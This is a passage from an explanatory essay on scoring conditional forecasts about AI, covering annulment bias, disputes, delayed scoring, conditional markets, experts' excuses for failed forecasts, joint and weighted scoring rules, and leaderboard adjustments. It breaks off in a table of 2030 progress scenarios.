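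An instalment of *Mantic Monday* describes a related complaint about Metaculus's scoring system at the time. Two bloggers, Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo, accepted that the system was proper but objected that it gave people the wrong incentives about whether to answer and how hard to work. On some questions even the worst possible forecast earned points, so a user could earn more by spending a second on each of a thousand questions than by spending an hour on one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that small rewards for taking part bring in more predictions, which make the site more useful. A lazy user's best strategy is to copy the community forecast, which leaves it unchanged.

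That reply is weaker for unlikely conditions. If a condition has a 5% chance of being met, research earns on average a twentieth of its usual reward, while copying takes no effort, so most of the forecasts could be copies of a few early guesses. Readers who saw the number of forecasters would then trust the result too much. A platform could multiply scores on such a question by 20, and the rule would stay proper if the factor were fixed in advance. But a forecaster's record would then depend heavily on the few unlikely conditions that were met. The next section discusses rules that try to avoid this.

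### When annulment depends on the outcome

So far, only the condition has determined whether a forecast counts. Disputes can make this depend on the outcome too. Suppose an AI law has passed, the true probability of harm given the law is 30%, and people later argue about whether the law met the question's definition. Because of these disputes, the platform annuls half of the forecasts where harm followed but only 10% of those where it didn't. For 100 such cases, the results are as follows.

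| | Cases | Annulled | Scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| No harm | 70 | 7 | 63 |
| Total | 100 | 22 | 78 |

The forecaster's expected Brier score is now

0.3 × 0.5 × (1 − r)² + 0.7 × 0.9 × r²

This is lowest when r equals 0.15/0.78, or about 19%. The same report is optimal under every other strictly proper score, because 19% is the true probability of harm among the cases the platform will score. Someone who honestly reports 30% gets an average Brier score of 0.167 in those cases, while someone who reports 19% gets 0.155. The honest forecaster also appears to overestimate the risk, since harm follows only 19% of the scored forecasts of 30%.

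The general formula is easiest to write in odds:

best odds to report = true odds × (share of harm cases scored / share of no-harm cases scored)

Here the true odds are 30 to 70, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, and the result is 15 to 63. If disputes removed half of all cases regardless of the outcome, the ratio would be 1 and the best report would still be 30%. Incentives can therefore be unbiased on a platform with many disputes, and biased on one with few if nearly all of them follow the same outcome.

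Harm might lead to disputes. After a billion-dollar accident, companies, lawmakers and journalists all have reason to argue about whether the law in force was really an AI law, but hardly anyone will check if nothing happens. The size of the effect in real AI questions is unknown, and the 50% and 10% used here are only for illustration.

Statisticians know the general problem from weather and economic forecasting. In *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues examine what happens when people judge forecasts only after extreme events. They draw on an earlier proof that multiplying a proper score by a weight that varies with the outcome makes it improper. They add that scoring the other cases as zero, rather than leaving them out, doesn't change how forecasters rank, so a platform can't remove the bias by recording annulled forecasts as zeros.

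*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a bias towards alarm. In its example, a shop runs out of strawberries by midday, and everyone then asks whether the forecast had predicted the rush. A forecaster who faces such questions only after a shortage should always predict one. The odds formula gives the same result, because the best report is 100% when no no-harm cases are scored. Journalists look for whoever predicted a disaster, while a platform may annul the forecasts that the disaster made contentious. AI forecasters may therefore face pressures in both directions, which won't necessarily cancel out.

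Ruling on the condition before anyone knows the outcome removes the most obvious source of bias, because the resolver can't react to harm that hasn't happened yet. Some bias still remains if vaguely worded laws cause both more disputes and more accidents, because annulling the vague cases changes which kinds of laws are scored. The remaining forecasts then describe what happens after clearly worded laws, which is a reasonable question but different from the platform's.

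### Conditions that can fail early but succeed only at the end

An early ruling isn't always possible. "Congress passes no AI law before 2028" fails as soon as an AI bill becomes law, but nobody can confirm it until 1 January 2028. The accident in the running example is the opposite case, because it could be confirmed whenever it happens, but nobody can rule it out until the end of 2029.

These patterns distort any track record that a platform compiles while questions are still open. If it reviews its forecasters in mid-2027, it can't yet score any forecasts for the no-law branch, and in the law branch it can score only the cases where the accident has already happened. The best record then belongs to whoever gave the highest probability of an accident after a law, even if that probability was far too high.

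Waiting for every question to close corrects the track record, but forecasters may still prefer to be scored sooner. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) shows that this impatience alone can make a proper score improper. In its example, Alice has won the first game of a best-of-three match against Bob. She can win the match in the second game, but Bob can win it only in the third. If each game is a coin toss, Alice has a 75% chance of winning the match. But by the paper's formula, a forecaster who values a score after the second game 20% more than one after the third does best to report 77% for Alice, or 23% rather than 25% for Bob. The discount gives scores a weight that depends on the outcome, as selective annulment does.

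To see whether real forecasters behave this way, Hoga and Lehmann took all 2,005 yes-or-no questions that Metaculus listed in August 2024 and sorted them by hand. For 775, the answer would come on a scheduled date, as with an election. For another 798, the event could happen early but could not be ruled out early, as with "Will Ukraine sever the land bridge between Crimea and Russia before 2024?" They left the rest out of the main analysis because those questions could only be ruled out early or were hard to classify. They also left out questions that might still have been open, because the questions that settle first are disproportionately those where the event happened surprisingly soon.

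Hoga and Lehmann then compared the calibration of 202 active forecasters on the two types of question. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time. When these forecasters said 25%, scheduled events happened 23.2% of the time and events that could come early happened 17.1% of the time. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared forecasts made by the same person and reweighted the sample to balance topics. According to their fitted model, events that happen 30% of the time received an average forecast of 32.9% if they were scheduled and 36.4% if they could come early. For events that happen 70% of the time, the averages were about 70% and 79%.

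There is good evidence for the overstatement, but impatience may not fully explain it. For 79% to be the best report for someone who believes 70%, an early score must be worth about 60% more than one at the deadline. That is a steep discount when the sample's median forecast horizon was only 118 days. Hoga and Lehmann suspect that the true incentive is even larger, because most people dislike being dishonest and so respond only partly to it.

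Another explanation is that people overestimate how often things change. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts gave change too high a probability and the status quo too low a one, according to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Hoga and Lehmann argue that the distortion isn't just a cognitive bias, citing a small set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen. Forecasts on those were too low, which is what impatience would produce. But someone who overestimates change would also give too low a probability to nothing happening, so these questions don't separate the two explanations. Only 2% to 3% of the study's predictions concerned AI. If impatience is the cause, the distortion should be worse on AI questions, because they usually run for years.

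Hoga and Lehmann consider paying more for later scores, abolishing rewards, and correcting the forecasts afterwards, but they prefer to hold back every score until a fixed date. For the example pair, Metaculus would publish no scores until the end of 2029, even if Congress passed a law and an accident followed within weeks. Forecasters would wait years for feedback, while a pundit whose prediction came true early would still get credit immediately.

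### Money tied up until the refund

Waiting costs traders in conditional markets money, because a refund without interest leaves them with less than they would have had in a savings account.

The called-off bet in the running example is a ticket that costs $0.70 and can pay $1. A trader who believes the probability is 80% thinks the ticket is 10 cents too cheap. Suppose everything settles in a year and the money could have earned 4% elsewhere.

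| Probability of the condition | Expected profit per ticket | Interest lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10.0 cents | 2.8 cents | +7.2 cents |
| 60% | 6.0 cents | 2.8 cents | +3.2 cents |
| 28% | 2.8 cents | 2.8 cents | 0 |
| 5% | 0.5 cents | 2.8 cents | −2.3 cents |

If the condition has a 5% chance of being met, a trader who is certain of the outcome still should not buy at $0.70. The expected profit is 5% of 30 cents, or 1.5 cents, which is less than the interest on the stake. Betting against the outcome ties up $0.30 and costs 1.2 cents in interest, so it pays only for someone who puts the probability below 46%. Traders whose probabilities lie anywhere from 46% to 100% therefore have no financial reason to move the price, so it is not a reliable 70% forecast.

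The same instalment of *Mantic Monday* discusses this problem for bets that run for a century. One remedy is for the market to invest the stakes in an index fund and pay out the growth, which would remove most of the interest cost in the table. Traders could still find better uses for their time, however. At 5% a year, money grows 131-fold in 100 years. By the column's estimate, a trader who also corrects a 5% mispricing ends with 138 times the stake, while one who finds shares that grow 6% a year ends with 339 times.

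Traders can also sell long before the final date, so someone who bets on rising temperatures can take a profit after ten years of being right. This works only if news arrives gradually and a buyer is willing to tie up money. When the condition is unlikely, few people will be willing to do that.

Hanson's method, which makes the refund a separate contract, is a better solution if the condition has an active market of its own. When the condition has a 5% chance, that contract is worth about 95 cents for each dollar refunded. A trader who buys the $0.70 ticket can sell the refund for about 66.5 cents, leaving only 3.5 cents invested. An expected profit of half a cent is attractive on that investment. But the trader now loses the 3.5 cents if the condition fails, and whoever buys the refund will want a discount for waiting.

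A dispute makes all of this worse because it delays the payout by an unknown amount. Traders who expect an argument over whether a law counts as AI regulation have to allow for both a longer wait and a possible refund.

### The forecaster's own escape hatch

Forecasters can also annul their own forecasts informally, without a platform's agreement. A commentator who predicted disaster "if scaling continues" can say, when no disaster comes, that scaling didn't really continue. The forecast then doesn't count against the commentator's reputation.

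If forecasters use this defence only after their forecasts fail, it produces the same bias as outcome-dependent annulment. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of disaster and expects to persuade the audience not to count half the cases where no disaster occurs. The best forecast to announce is then 75%, by the odds formula.

Tetlock collected the best-known evidence on how experts behave when their forecasts fail. For almost 20 years Tetlock asked political experts to give probabilities for future events and then questioned them about the results. An earlier chapter by Tetlock, *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, describes studies that followed experts' reactions to the success or failure of conditional forecasts in particular. *Expert Political Judgment* lists seven defences. In LeCompte's summary, experts argued that

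- the test of the forecast was logically flawed
- an unlikely outside shock intervened
- the forecast nearly came true
- it was right but the timing was off
- politics is hopelessly unpredictable
- it was the right mistake to make, given the stakes
- they had bad luck.

The claim that the condition was never met belongs with the first of these, because it says that events never tested the forecast.

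Tetlock also measured how far the experts changed their minds. Before an event, the experts estimated its probability if their own view of the situation was correct, and again if a rival view was. Bayes' theorem then determines how much confidence they should lose in their view if the forecast fails. For example, suppose an expert is 80% confident in a theory that gives an event a 90% chance, while the rival theory gives it 30%. If the event doesn't happen, the expert's confidence should fall to about 36%.

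Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who combine many small ones. After a failed forecast, foxes moved 59% of the distance that the theorem requires and hedgehogs moved 19%. In the example, a fox would end up at 54% confidence and a hedgehog at 72%. After a successful forecast, foxes moved 60%, almost the same share as after a failure, while hedgehogs moved 80%, about four times their share after a failure.

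In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book, Collins notes that many experts claimed their own failed forecasts had nearly come true, but almost none made the same allowance for others. Tetlock told the radio producer WNYC Studios that hedgehogs often belong to political or theoretical movements whose supporters help them find excuses.

Still, a self-serving defence can be correct. Lakens, a psychologist who writes about research methods, points out that scientists never test a theory by itself, but always together with assumptions about their instruments, the conditions of the experiment, and everything else staying equal. If the prediction fails, the theory or any of the assumptions could be wrong. A forecaster who said "if no law passes, there will be an accident" has made no mistake if a law passes and no accident follows, and the standard annulment rule allows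 this defence.

Tetlock rescored the experts to test the objection. Hedgehogs and foxes were about equally likely to dispute that events had refuted their forecasts, so allowing for those disputes didn't close the gap in accuracy. Partial credit for near misses helped the hedgehogs, who had more misses to excuse, but they matched the foxes only when the credit was implausibly generous. This answers the objection for the two groups as a whole, but it doesn't show whether any single excuse was valid. A better check on a single forecaster is whether they would also have given up the credit if the forecast had succeeded. A platform can test this by asking forecasters, before they know the outcome, whether the condition was met.

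Elon Musk's forecast about self-driving taxis shows how a forecast can gain a condition after it is made. In April 2019, Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. According to Gizmodo's *Robotaxis by 2020*, he said that regulators wouldn't approve them everywhere but was confident that they would somewhere, so his prediction included approval. A year later, Electrek's *Tesla’s robotaxi plan is still on for this year* (2020) reported that the plan was on track "pending regulatory approval". Approval had become a condition. The Drive called this Musk's "failsafe" and noted that no robotaxis were available.

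Musk also used the defence about timing, telling investors that "punctuality is not my strong suit" (Business Insider, *Elon Musk admits Tesla's plan for a million-strong robotaxi network may not*, 2020). The defence about regulators is unconvincing because the technology evidently wasn't ready in 2020, whatever regulators might have decided. Between the forecast and June 2025, Tesla upgraded its onboard computer twice and replaced much of its hand-written driving code with an AI-only approach (Fortune, 2025).

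In the late 1950s, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years, "unless the rules bar it from competition", in a passage reproduced by the blog Conversable Economist (2020). When the decade passed without a computer champion, Simon could have pointed to the rules, but he seems not to have done so. He later said the forecast had been off by a factor of four, according to *A Prediction Ahead of its Time*, an encyclopaedia entry. He was partly defending the forecast as a matter of timing, but he conceded that it had failed. The entry leaves out the condition and recasts the prediction as one about beating a grandmaster. The computer scientist William Rapaport also left out the condition when he e-mailed Simon in 1998 to ask for the source, under the heading *citation needed for your prediction about chess*.

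## Scoring rules that still work when the condition is disputed

A platform that annuls every forecast with a disputed condition learns nothing from those questions, even when nobody disputes the outcome. It could instead score the condition and the outcome together, use a panel's votes to weight the branches where the condition was and wasn't met, publish scores under both readings of the condition, or fall back on a clearer question that it named in advance.

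Three forecasters give the following answers to the earlier question of whether an AI accident will cause at least $1 billion of damage if Congress passes no AI law.

| Forecaster | Chance of no law | Chance of an accident given no law | Chance of an accident given a law |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| C | 90% | 20% | 20% |

The accident happens, and Congress has passed a defence bill with a few pages on AI. A panel of judges splits 60 to 40 in favour of saying the bill was not an AI law, which would mean the condition was met. (The next section covers how to choose judges.) If the platform annuls the question, it ranks nobody, even though C forecast the accident worst however one reads the bill, because C gave it a lower chance than A and B did in both branches.

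*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that few scoring rules exist specifically for conditional forecasts. Much of the theory behind the alternatives to annulment comes from statistical work on a related problem, scoring a forecast when only part of the range of results matters.

### Scoring the condition and the outcome together

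Each forecaster's three numbers imply a probability for every combination of condition and outcome. For A, the chance of no law and an accident is 0.9 × 0.6, or 54%. The other probabilities are 36% for no law and no accident, 3% for a law and an accident, and 7% for a law and no accident. A joint score compares these four probabilities with the combination that occurred.

The log score shows what this adds. By the definition of conditional probability, the chance of the condition and the outcome together is the chance of the condition times the chance of the outcome given the condition. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, known as the chain rule:

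ln P(condition and outcome) = ln P(condition) + ln P(outcome given condition)

The last term is the score that the standard method awards when the condition comes true. The term before it adds an ordinary log score for the forecast of the condition itself. If everyone agreed that there was no law, A would score −0.11 for the condition and −0.51 for the outcome, or −0.62 in total. If everyone agreed that there was a law, A would score −2.30 for the condition and −1.20 for the outcome, or −3.51 in total (the difference is due to rounding). B would score −1.61 in total either way.

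The joint log score is strictly proper, so honest answers to all three questions earn the best expected score. It also penalizes forecasters who try to avoid a bad score by denying that the condition was met, as in the previous section. A commentator who gave a 90% chance that scaling would continue, and later argues that it didn't, scores −2.30 on that question because they gave that outcome only a 10% chance.

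Knowing how well people predicted the condition can also help tell good forecasters from bad ones. A simulation in *Forecaster's Dilemma* compared a forecaster who knew part of what determined a number with one who knew only its long-run distribution, when only the top 5% of results mattered. Under a score that, like annulment, used only the forecast within the top 5%, their averages differed by at most about 0.002. Under a score that also counted the probability of reaching the top 5%, they differed by 0.040. De Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025) proved in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that the second kind of score gives the most powerful test for comparing two forecasts on a region of interest, and that the first kind has no such best test. How much a platform would gain on AI questions depends on how much its forecasters differ in predicting the condition.

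Platforms that prefer the Brier score can add a Brier score for the condition to a Brier score for the branch that occurred. A sum of proper scores is proper, as *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) notes, and *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* (2016) covers scores of this type. The platform has to choose how much each score counts, and that choice can change the ranking.

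In a market, the log score has the further advantage that a called-off bet leaves the market's estimate for the condition unchanged, and Hanson proved that it is the only rule for which this is true. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson 2007) describes a market in which each trader changes the current forecast and earns the difference between the new score and the old one. A trader who changes only the chance of an accident given no law neither gains nor loses if a law passes, so the joint market includes the called-off bet.

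Joint forecasts get harder to handle as the number of questions grows. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 combinations of answers. Hanson showed that paying for forecasts on all the combinations need not cost more than paying for forecasts on the individual questions, but that updating the prices can take an impractical amount of computing. Hanson, Twardy and colleagues report in *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* that DAGGRE, a market of this kind that ran from 2011 to 2013, handled about 100 claims at a time. A single conditional pair needs only three numbers, so computing is not an obstacle.

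The more serious objection is that the joint score also measures how well someone forecasts the condition, so an engineer who understands AI accidents but not Congress could lose to someone with the opposite strengths. De Punder and colleagues give an example in which a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws the silver one. Jim correctly believes that there is one silver ball, while Pam thinks there are two. Pam still gets the better expected log score because she is right about the number of blue balls, which has nothing to do with the car. A platform can limit this problem by publishing the condition and outcome terms separately as well as their sum.

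Joint scoring doesn't help much with unlikely conditions either. It gives everyone some score on every settled question, but it still tests a forecast for a branch with a 5% chance only 5% of the time. Boeken and colleagues note that if a condition has no chance of coming true, a forecast that depends on it can be wrong without any observation showing it.

Someone still has to rule on the condition, and forecasters now have to allow for mistaken rulings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a fixed share of resolutions are wrong. If resolvers get 5% of rulings wrong in each direction, a forecaster who is 99% sure of the condition should report about 94%. The correction is small, but the log score penalises confident mistakes so heavily that ignoring it can make a forecaster's score much worse.

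### Weighting the branches by the judges' votes

A platform can use a split verdict directly. Let w be the share of judges who say that the condition was met, which is 0.6 in the example. When the outcome happens, the weighted conditional log score is

w × ln P(outcome given condition) + (1 − w) × ln P(outcome given no condition)

A scores 0.6 × (−0.51) + 0.4 × (−1.20) ≈ −0.79, which is better than B's −0.92 and C's −1.61. We can apply the same weights to the joint score, which adds a term for the condition.

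| Forecaster | Condition | Outcome (weighted conditional score) | Weighted joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.98 | −0.79 | −1.77 |
| B | −0.69 | −0.92 | −1.61 |
| C | −0.98 | −1.61 | −2.59 |

B now ranks first. A forecast the accident better, by 0.13, because most of the weight fell on the branch where A had said 60%. But A was also 90% sure that there would be no law, and two in five judges thought there was one. On that forecast, A scored 0.29 worse than B, whose 50% was close to the panel's 60%.

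Forecaster A leads on the conditional score when more than about 42% of the judges say the condition was met, but leads on the joint score only when more than about 66% do. Between those figures, the choice of rule decides who wins, so the platform should choose it before anyone forecasts. The conditional score is better for learning who understands accidents, and the joint score for learning whose overall picture of the future was best.

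Weighting makes the score less sensitive to a single vote than majority rule does. If 100 judges split almost evenly, one changed vote can move A's conditional score from −1.20 to −0.51 under majority rule, but moves it by only 0.007 under weighting.

The trouble is what forecasters have to predict. Let Y be 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it doesn't, and suppose a forecaster reports r for the branch where the condition is met. Under a weighted Brier score, the expected penalty is

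E[w(Y − r)²]

where E means the forecaster's expected value, taken before the outcome and the votes are known. The penalty is smallest when E[w(Y − r)] is zero, which gives

r = E[wY] / E[w]

The weighted log score leads to the same answer. *An Axiomatic Study of Scoring Rule Markets* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2017) gives the general formula for scores that reward reporting a ratio of two expected values, and the weighted log score is one case. If every w is 0 or 1, it becomes the rule for annulled forecasts in the previous section.

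The ratio is a forecast of the share of all the judges' "met" votes that will fall on cases where the outcome happens. Barring coincidences, this equals the true conditional probability in only two situations. In the first, the judges give no weight to "met" when the condition failed, and the weight they give it when the condition was met doesn't depend on the outcome. In the second, the outcome is equally likely whether or not the condition was met, and it doesn't affect the votes.

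Suppose A expects that 80% of judges will say "no law" when there really was none, and 30% will say so when there was one. In 100 futures that match A's beliefs, 90 have no law and 10 have a law. The judges' votes for "a law" then add up to 18 futures' worth of weight from the no-law futures, where they are mistaken, and only 7 from the futures with a law. A's best report for an accident given a law is

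(18 × 0.6 + 7 × 0.3) / 25 = 52%

although A believes the chance is 30%. A's best report given no law barely changes, from 60% to 59%. The mistaken votes come mostly from the common branch, so they swamp the rare one. Anyone who compared A's two reports would see a gap of 7 percentage points between the branches where A believes in a gap of 30.

Under the weighted joint score, the best report for the condition is also the average vote the forecaster expects. With these judges, A should have said 75%, not 90%. B may therefore have won the example by being better at predicting the panel rather than Congress. Splitting every question evenly between the branches would be worse still. With a fixed weight, E[wY]/E[w] = P(Y), so forecasters would do best to ignore the condition and report the overall probability of an accident in both branches.

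The same idea gives a market with partial refunds. In Frongillo and Waggoner's design, traders buy one contract with units of another instead of cash. Here the first contract would pay w if the accident happens, and the second would pay w regardless. A trader who buys the called-off bet at $0.70 would pay $0.42 after a 60% vote and collect $0.60 if there was an accident. Someone who buys at $0.60 and later sells at $0.70 makes $0.10 times w, so they don't know their exact profit until the judges vote. Frongillo and Waggoner proved that traders in such a market can always reduce their worst possible loss, but can't always turn a position into a fixed sum of cash. The proof assumes that the second contract always pays something, so it doesn't cover a market where the judges can give a condition zero weight.

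### Publishing the scores under both readings

A platform that doesn't trust its judges to produce meaningful weights can report the score a forecast would have received under each ruling, as the conditional log scores in the example do.

| Forecaster | If the bill was not an AI law | If the bill was an AI law |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| B | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| C | −1.61 | −1.61 |

C is last in both columns, so the dispute doesn't affect its rank, but A and B swap places. Readers with a view on the bill can use the column that matches it, and others at least know that the order of A and B depends on the dispute.

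Ten separate disputes would produce 1,024 possible leaderboards, too many to read. But it's easy to check whether one forecaster's lead over another would survive every ruling. It would if the lead on the settled questions stays positive after adding the result that is worse for the leader on each disputed question. On the bill, A either gains 0.41 on B or loses 0.29, so if A is already more than 0.29 ahead, no ruling on it can put B in front.

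Publishing both scores leaves forecasters unsure which one to aim for. In the earlier procurement law example, the honest answer was 30% under one reading and 10% under the other, so no single answer can be best under both. The platform can solve this by asking for a forecast under each reading, if it can foresee the dispute. If it can't, forecasters will answer for the reading they expect readers to care about.

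A tournament with one prize also needs one winner, and forecasters will advertise whichever of their two scores is better. Double reporting therefore works better in a research survey or an audit of a track record than in a contest.

### Falling back on a clearer question

Another way to avoid a contested ruling is to name a duller condition in advance that is easy to check. For "no AI law", the fallback might be that Congress enacts no statute with "artificial intelligence" in its title. If D is 1 when the main condition is disputed and 0 when it isn't, the score is

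(1 − D) × (score on the main condition) + D × (score on the fallback)

Each score applies to the branch that occurred under that condition. Forecasters should answer separately for the two conditions, since the defence bill might count as an AI law under one but not the other.

This formula counts the fallback forecast only after a dispute, so forecasters do best by reporting the chance of an accident given both the fallback condition and a dispute. If accidents tend to start arguments about the law, that chance is higher than the chance given the fallback condition alone. Scoring the fallback whether or not anyone disputes the main condition fixes this problem. Forecasters then have a reason to answer the fallback question honestly, and everyone who answered both of its branches gets a score.

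The main forecast still has the problems of selective annulment, and people have to make more forecasts. A title is also a crude test, because Congress could regulate AI developers in a bill named after something else. A fallback that misses such a bill is of little use for learning about regulation. But a broader fallback can be more likely to come true than the original condition, which gives forecasters more reason to research it.

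The simplest fallback is to drop the condition and score each forecaster's overall probability of the outcome, which their answers already imply. A's is 57% (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.3), B's is 40% and C's is 20%. Their log scores are −0.56, −0.92 and −1.61, so A comes first, and nobody has to decide what the bill was.

Statisticians use the same approach when they can observe only part of a result. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes how they reduce the forecast to the same level of detail as the observation and then score it. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, apply this to seven-day flood forecasts. If the river hasn't flooded after seven days, nobody knows when it will, so they score only what the forecast implied about those seven days.

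With this fallback, disputes can depend on the outcome without distorting the forecasts. The chain rule also works in the other order:

ln P(condition and outcome) = ln P(outcome) + ln P(condition given outcome)

The platform always scores the outcome term and adds the other term when it can settle the condition. Honest forecasts remain best as long as, for a given outcome, a dispute is equally likely whether or not the condition was met. Dispute rates can still differ between outcomes, for example if half of all accidents lead to a dispute and hardly any quiet years do. But the requirement may not hold for AI laws. If Congress passes nothing, there is nothing to argue about, so most disputes will come from cases where it passed something. Forecasters could then gain by overstating the chance of no law.

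When the condition goes unsettled, the score provides no evidence about how the condition relates to the outcome. Someone who gave the accident a 57% chance in both branches would get the same −0.56 as A. This is a large loss for a policymaker who wanted to know what difference a law makes, but a smaller one than voiding the whole question.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

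When a condition fails, the platform annuls the same branch for everybody. Forecasters would still have the same questions left if they all answered both branches of every question, but in practice people skip questions, and some answer only the branch that interests them. One forecaster's remaining questions can then be much easier than another's.

*An IRT forecasting model* makes the general point that an average Brier score depends on which events a person chose to forecast. Suppose a typical forecaster scores 0.05 on easy questions and 0.25 on hard ones. Someone with eight easy and two hard questions left will average 0.09, while an equally good forecaster with two easy and eight hard ones left will average 0.21.

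ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of AI systems and people, ran into this problem. It first ranked forecasters by their plain Brier scores, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, this stopped working when they answered different questions. The benchmark then adjusted each score for difficulty. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) gives the formula:

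adjusted score = Brier score − difficulty of the question + average difficulty

For questions taken from prediction markets, the market's Brier score is the measure of difficulty. For other questions, a statistical model splits the scores into a part due to the forecaster and a part due to the question. Since March 2026 the leaderboard has converted the result into a "Brier Index", which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess.

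A smaller platform can subtract the average Brier score on each question, as *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) does. Both forecasters in the example would then score zero, which is right because both are typical. Either method needs enough people answering each question to estimate its difficulty, which is a problem for unlikely branches because they attract few careful forecasts.

Adjustment also can't replace a shared set of questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* objects that the benchmark's superforecasters, people with outstanding records, answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the comparison, but the objection is fair, because the adjustment has to assume that each question is about equally hard for both groups. To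 compare two forecasters on conditional questions, a platform should start with the scored branches that both answered.

Forecasters with few questions left after annulments also tend to end up at the top or bottom of a leaderboard, because luck matters more in a small sample. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) treats every question that a forecaster didn't attempt as an average performance, which pulls the scores of people who answered few questions towards zero. A platform could do the same with annulled questions once it has adjusted the scores for difficulty, but not with raw Brier scores, where zero is a perfect result.

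None of this corrects the bias from annulling the wrong questions. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), which tests AI forecasters on simulated worlds, warns that selecting questions by the probability being forecast could penalise good forecasts. Selecting them by something forecasters can see in the question, such as its topic or deadline, does not. Correcting for the selection hardly changed the ranking of 24 models in that benchmark, but its designers had controlled the selection, whereas a platform doesn't control which of its conditions people will dispute.

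A leaderboard should therefore show what share of each forecaster's forecasts were annulled, with separate figures for failed and disputed conditions. It should also show how often the outcome happened in the disputed cases, which the platform can usually find out. In the previous section's example of selective annulment, harm followed in 68% of the annulled cases but only 19% of the scored ones. A reader who saw those figures would know not to trust the track record, even though most forecasts had been scored.

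### Many questions that depend on one condition

A tournament on AI might ask 50 questions that all begin "if scaling continues". Because all 50 depend on one observation of the condition, a single ruling determines whether the forecasts count, and a single dispute can annul them all.

Shared causes also let gamblers beat good forecasters. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with questions about American politics in 2025, asked before the 2024 presidential election, whose result affects many of the answers. An honest forecaster averages over both possible winners, while a gambler picks one and answers every question as if that candidate had won.

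They then work out a simpler version with coins. Someone secretly flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, each of N later flips has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, each has a one-third chance. One forecaster bets that the secret flip was heads and always gives later flips a 67% chance of heads. Another bets that it was tails and always gives 33%, and a calibrated forecaster gives 50%. Their expected log scores are as follows.

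| Forecast for each flip | Hidden coin landed heads | Hidden coin landed tails |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | −0.64N | −0.87N |
| 33% | −0.87N | −0.64N |
| 50% (calibrated) | −0.69N | −0.69N |

The calibrated forecaster doesn't have the highest expected score in either world. Over 100 flips, this forecaster can expect −69, while one of the gamblers can expect −64 and will very probably win. Averaged over both worlds, each gambler expects only −75, so the log score still rewards honesty, but a prize for first place encourages gambling. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing answers to raise the chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right.

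Conditional questions can remove this gamble. If the contest asked about each flip given a hidden head and given a hidden tail, an honest forecaster would say 67% and 33%, and would score −0.64N whichever way the coin landed. But this requires a clear ruling on the condition. If judges might misread the coin, contestants can gamble on the ruling instead, and a contestant who guesses it correctly will improve all of their answers.

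When several questions share a condition, the joint score should count the forecast of that condition only once, because by the chain rule the chance of the condition enters the joint probability of all the outcomes only once. A platform that calculates a joint score for each question and adds them up counts the same forecast every time. Suppose that ten questions share the disputed AI law, and that A and B give the same answers and get the same results on each as in the example. B leads by 1.63 if the platform counts the condition ten times, but A leads by 0.99 if it counts the condition once.

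Contest organisers can reduce the role of luck by choosing questions whose answers are as unrelated as possible, as *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends. This is difficult for AI, where a few conditions about scaling and regulation affect almost everything else. Paleka and colleagues suggest testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that no single event, such as an election, affects all the tests. A platform with many questions on one condition can also average each forecaster's conditional scores within that condition before averaging across conditions. Fifty questions about scaling would then count as much as one question about a treaty. This stops a single ruling on a disputed condition from deciding the leaderboard, but it may give the fifty questions too little weight, since 50 outcomes contain more information than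 one.

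## Using panels, peers and consistency checks when events cannot settle a forecast

The scoring rules in the previous section all use an observed outcome, and most also need a ruling on the condition. Some forecasts about AI have no outcome that anyone can observe. No single event would show that AI progress had become "rapid". If Congress passes an AI law, nobody can observe whether an accident would have happened without it.

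When events cannot settle a forecast, researchers can still score it using other people's judgments, a method they call intersubjective resolution. They can ask a panel of experts for a verdict years later, or compare each forecaster with their peers straight away. They can also check whether a forecaster's predictions are consistent with each other, which requires no outside judgment.

### Three scenarios for 2030

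The Forecasting Research Institute began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys. In the first survey, all three groups read three scenarios for the end of 2030.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
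|---|---|---|---|
| Research | AI reviews the literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs with human assistants make fast improvements | AI does years of research in months or days |
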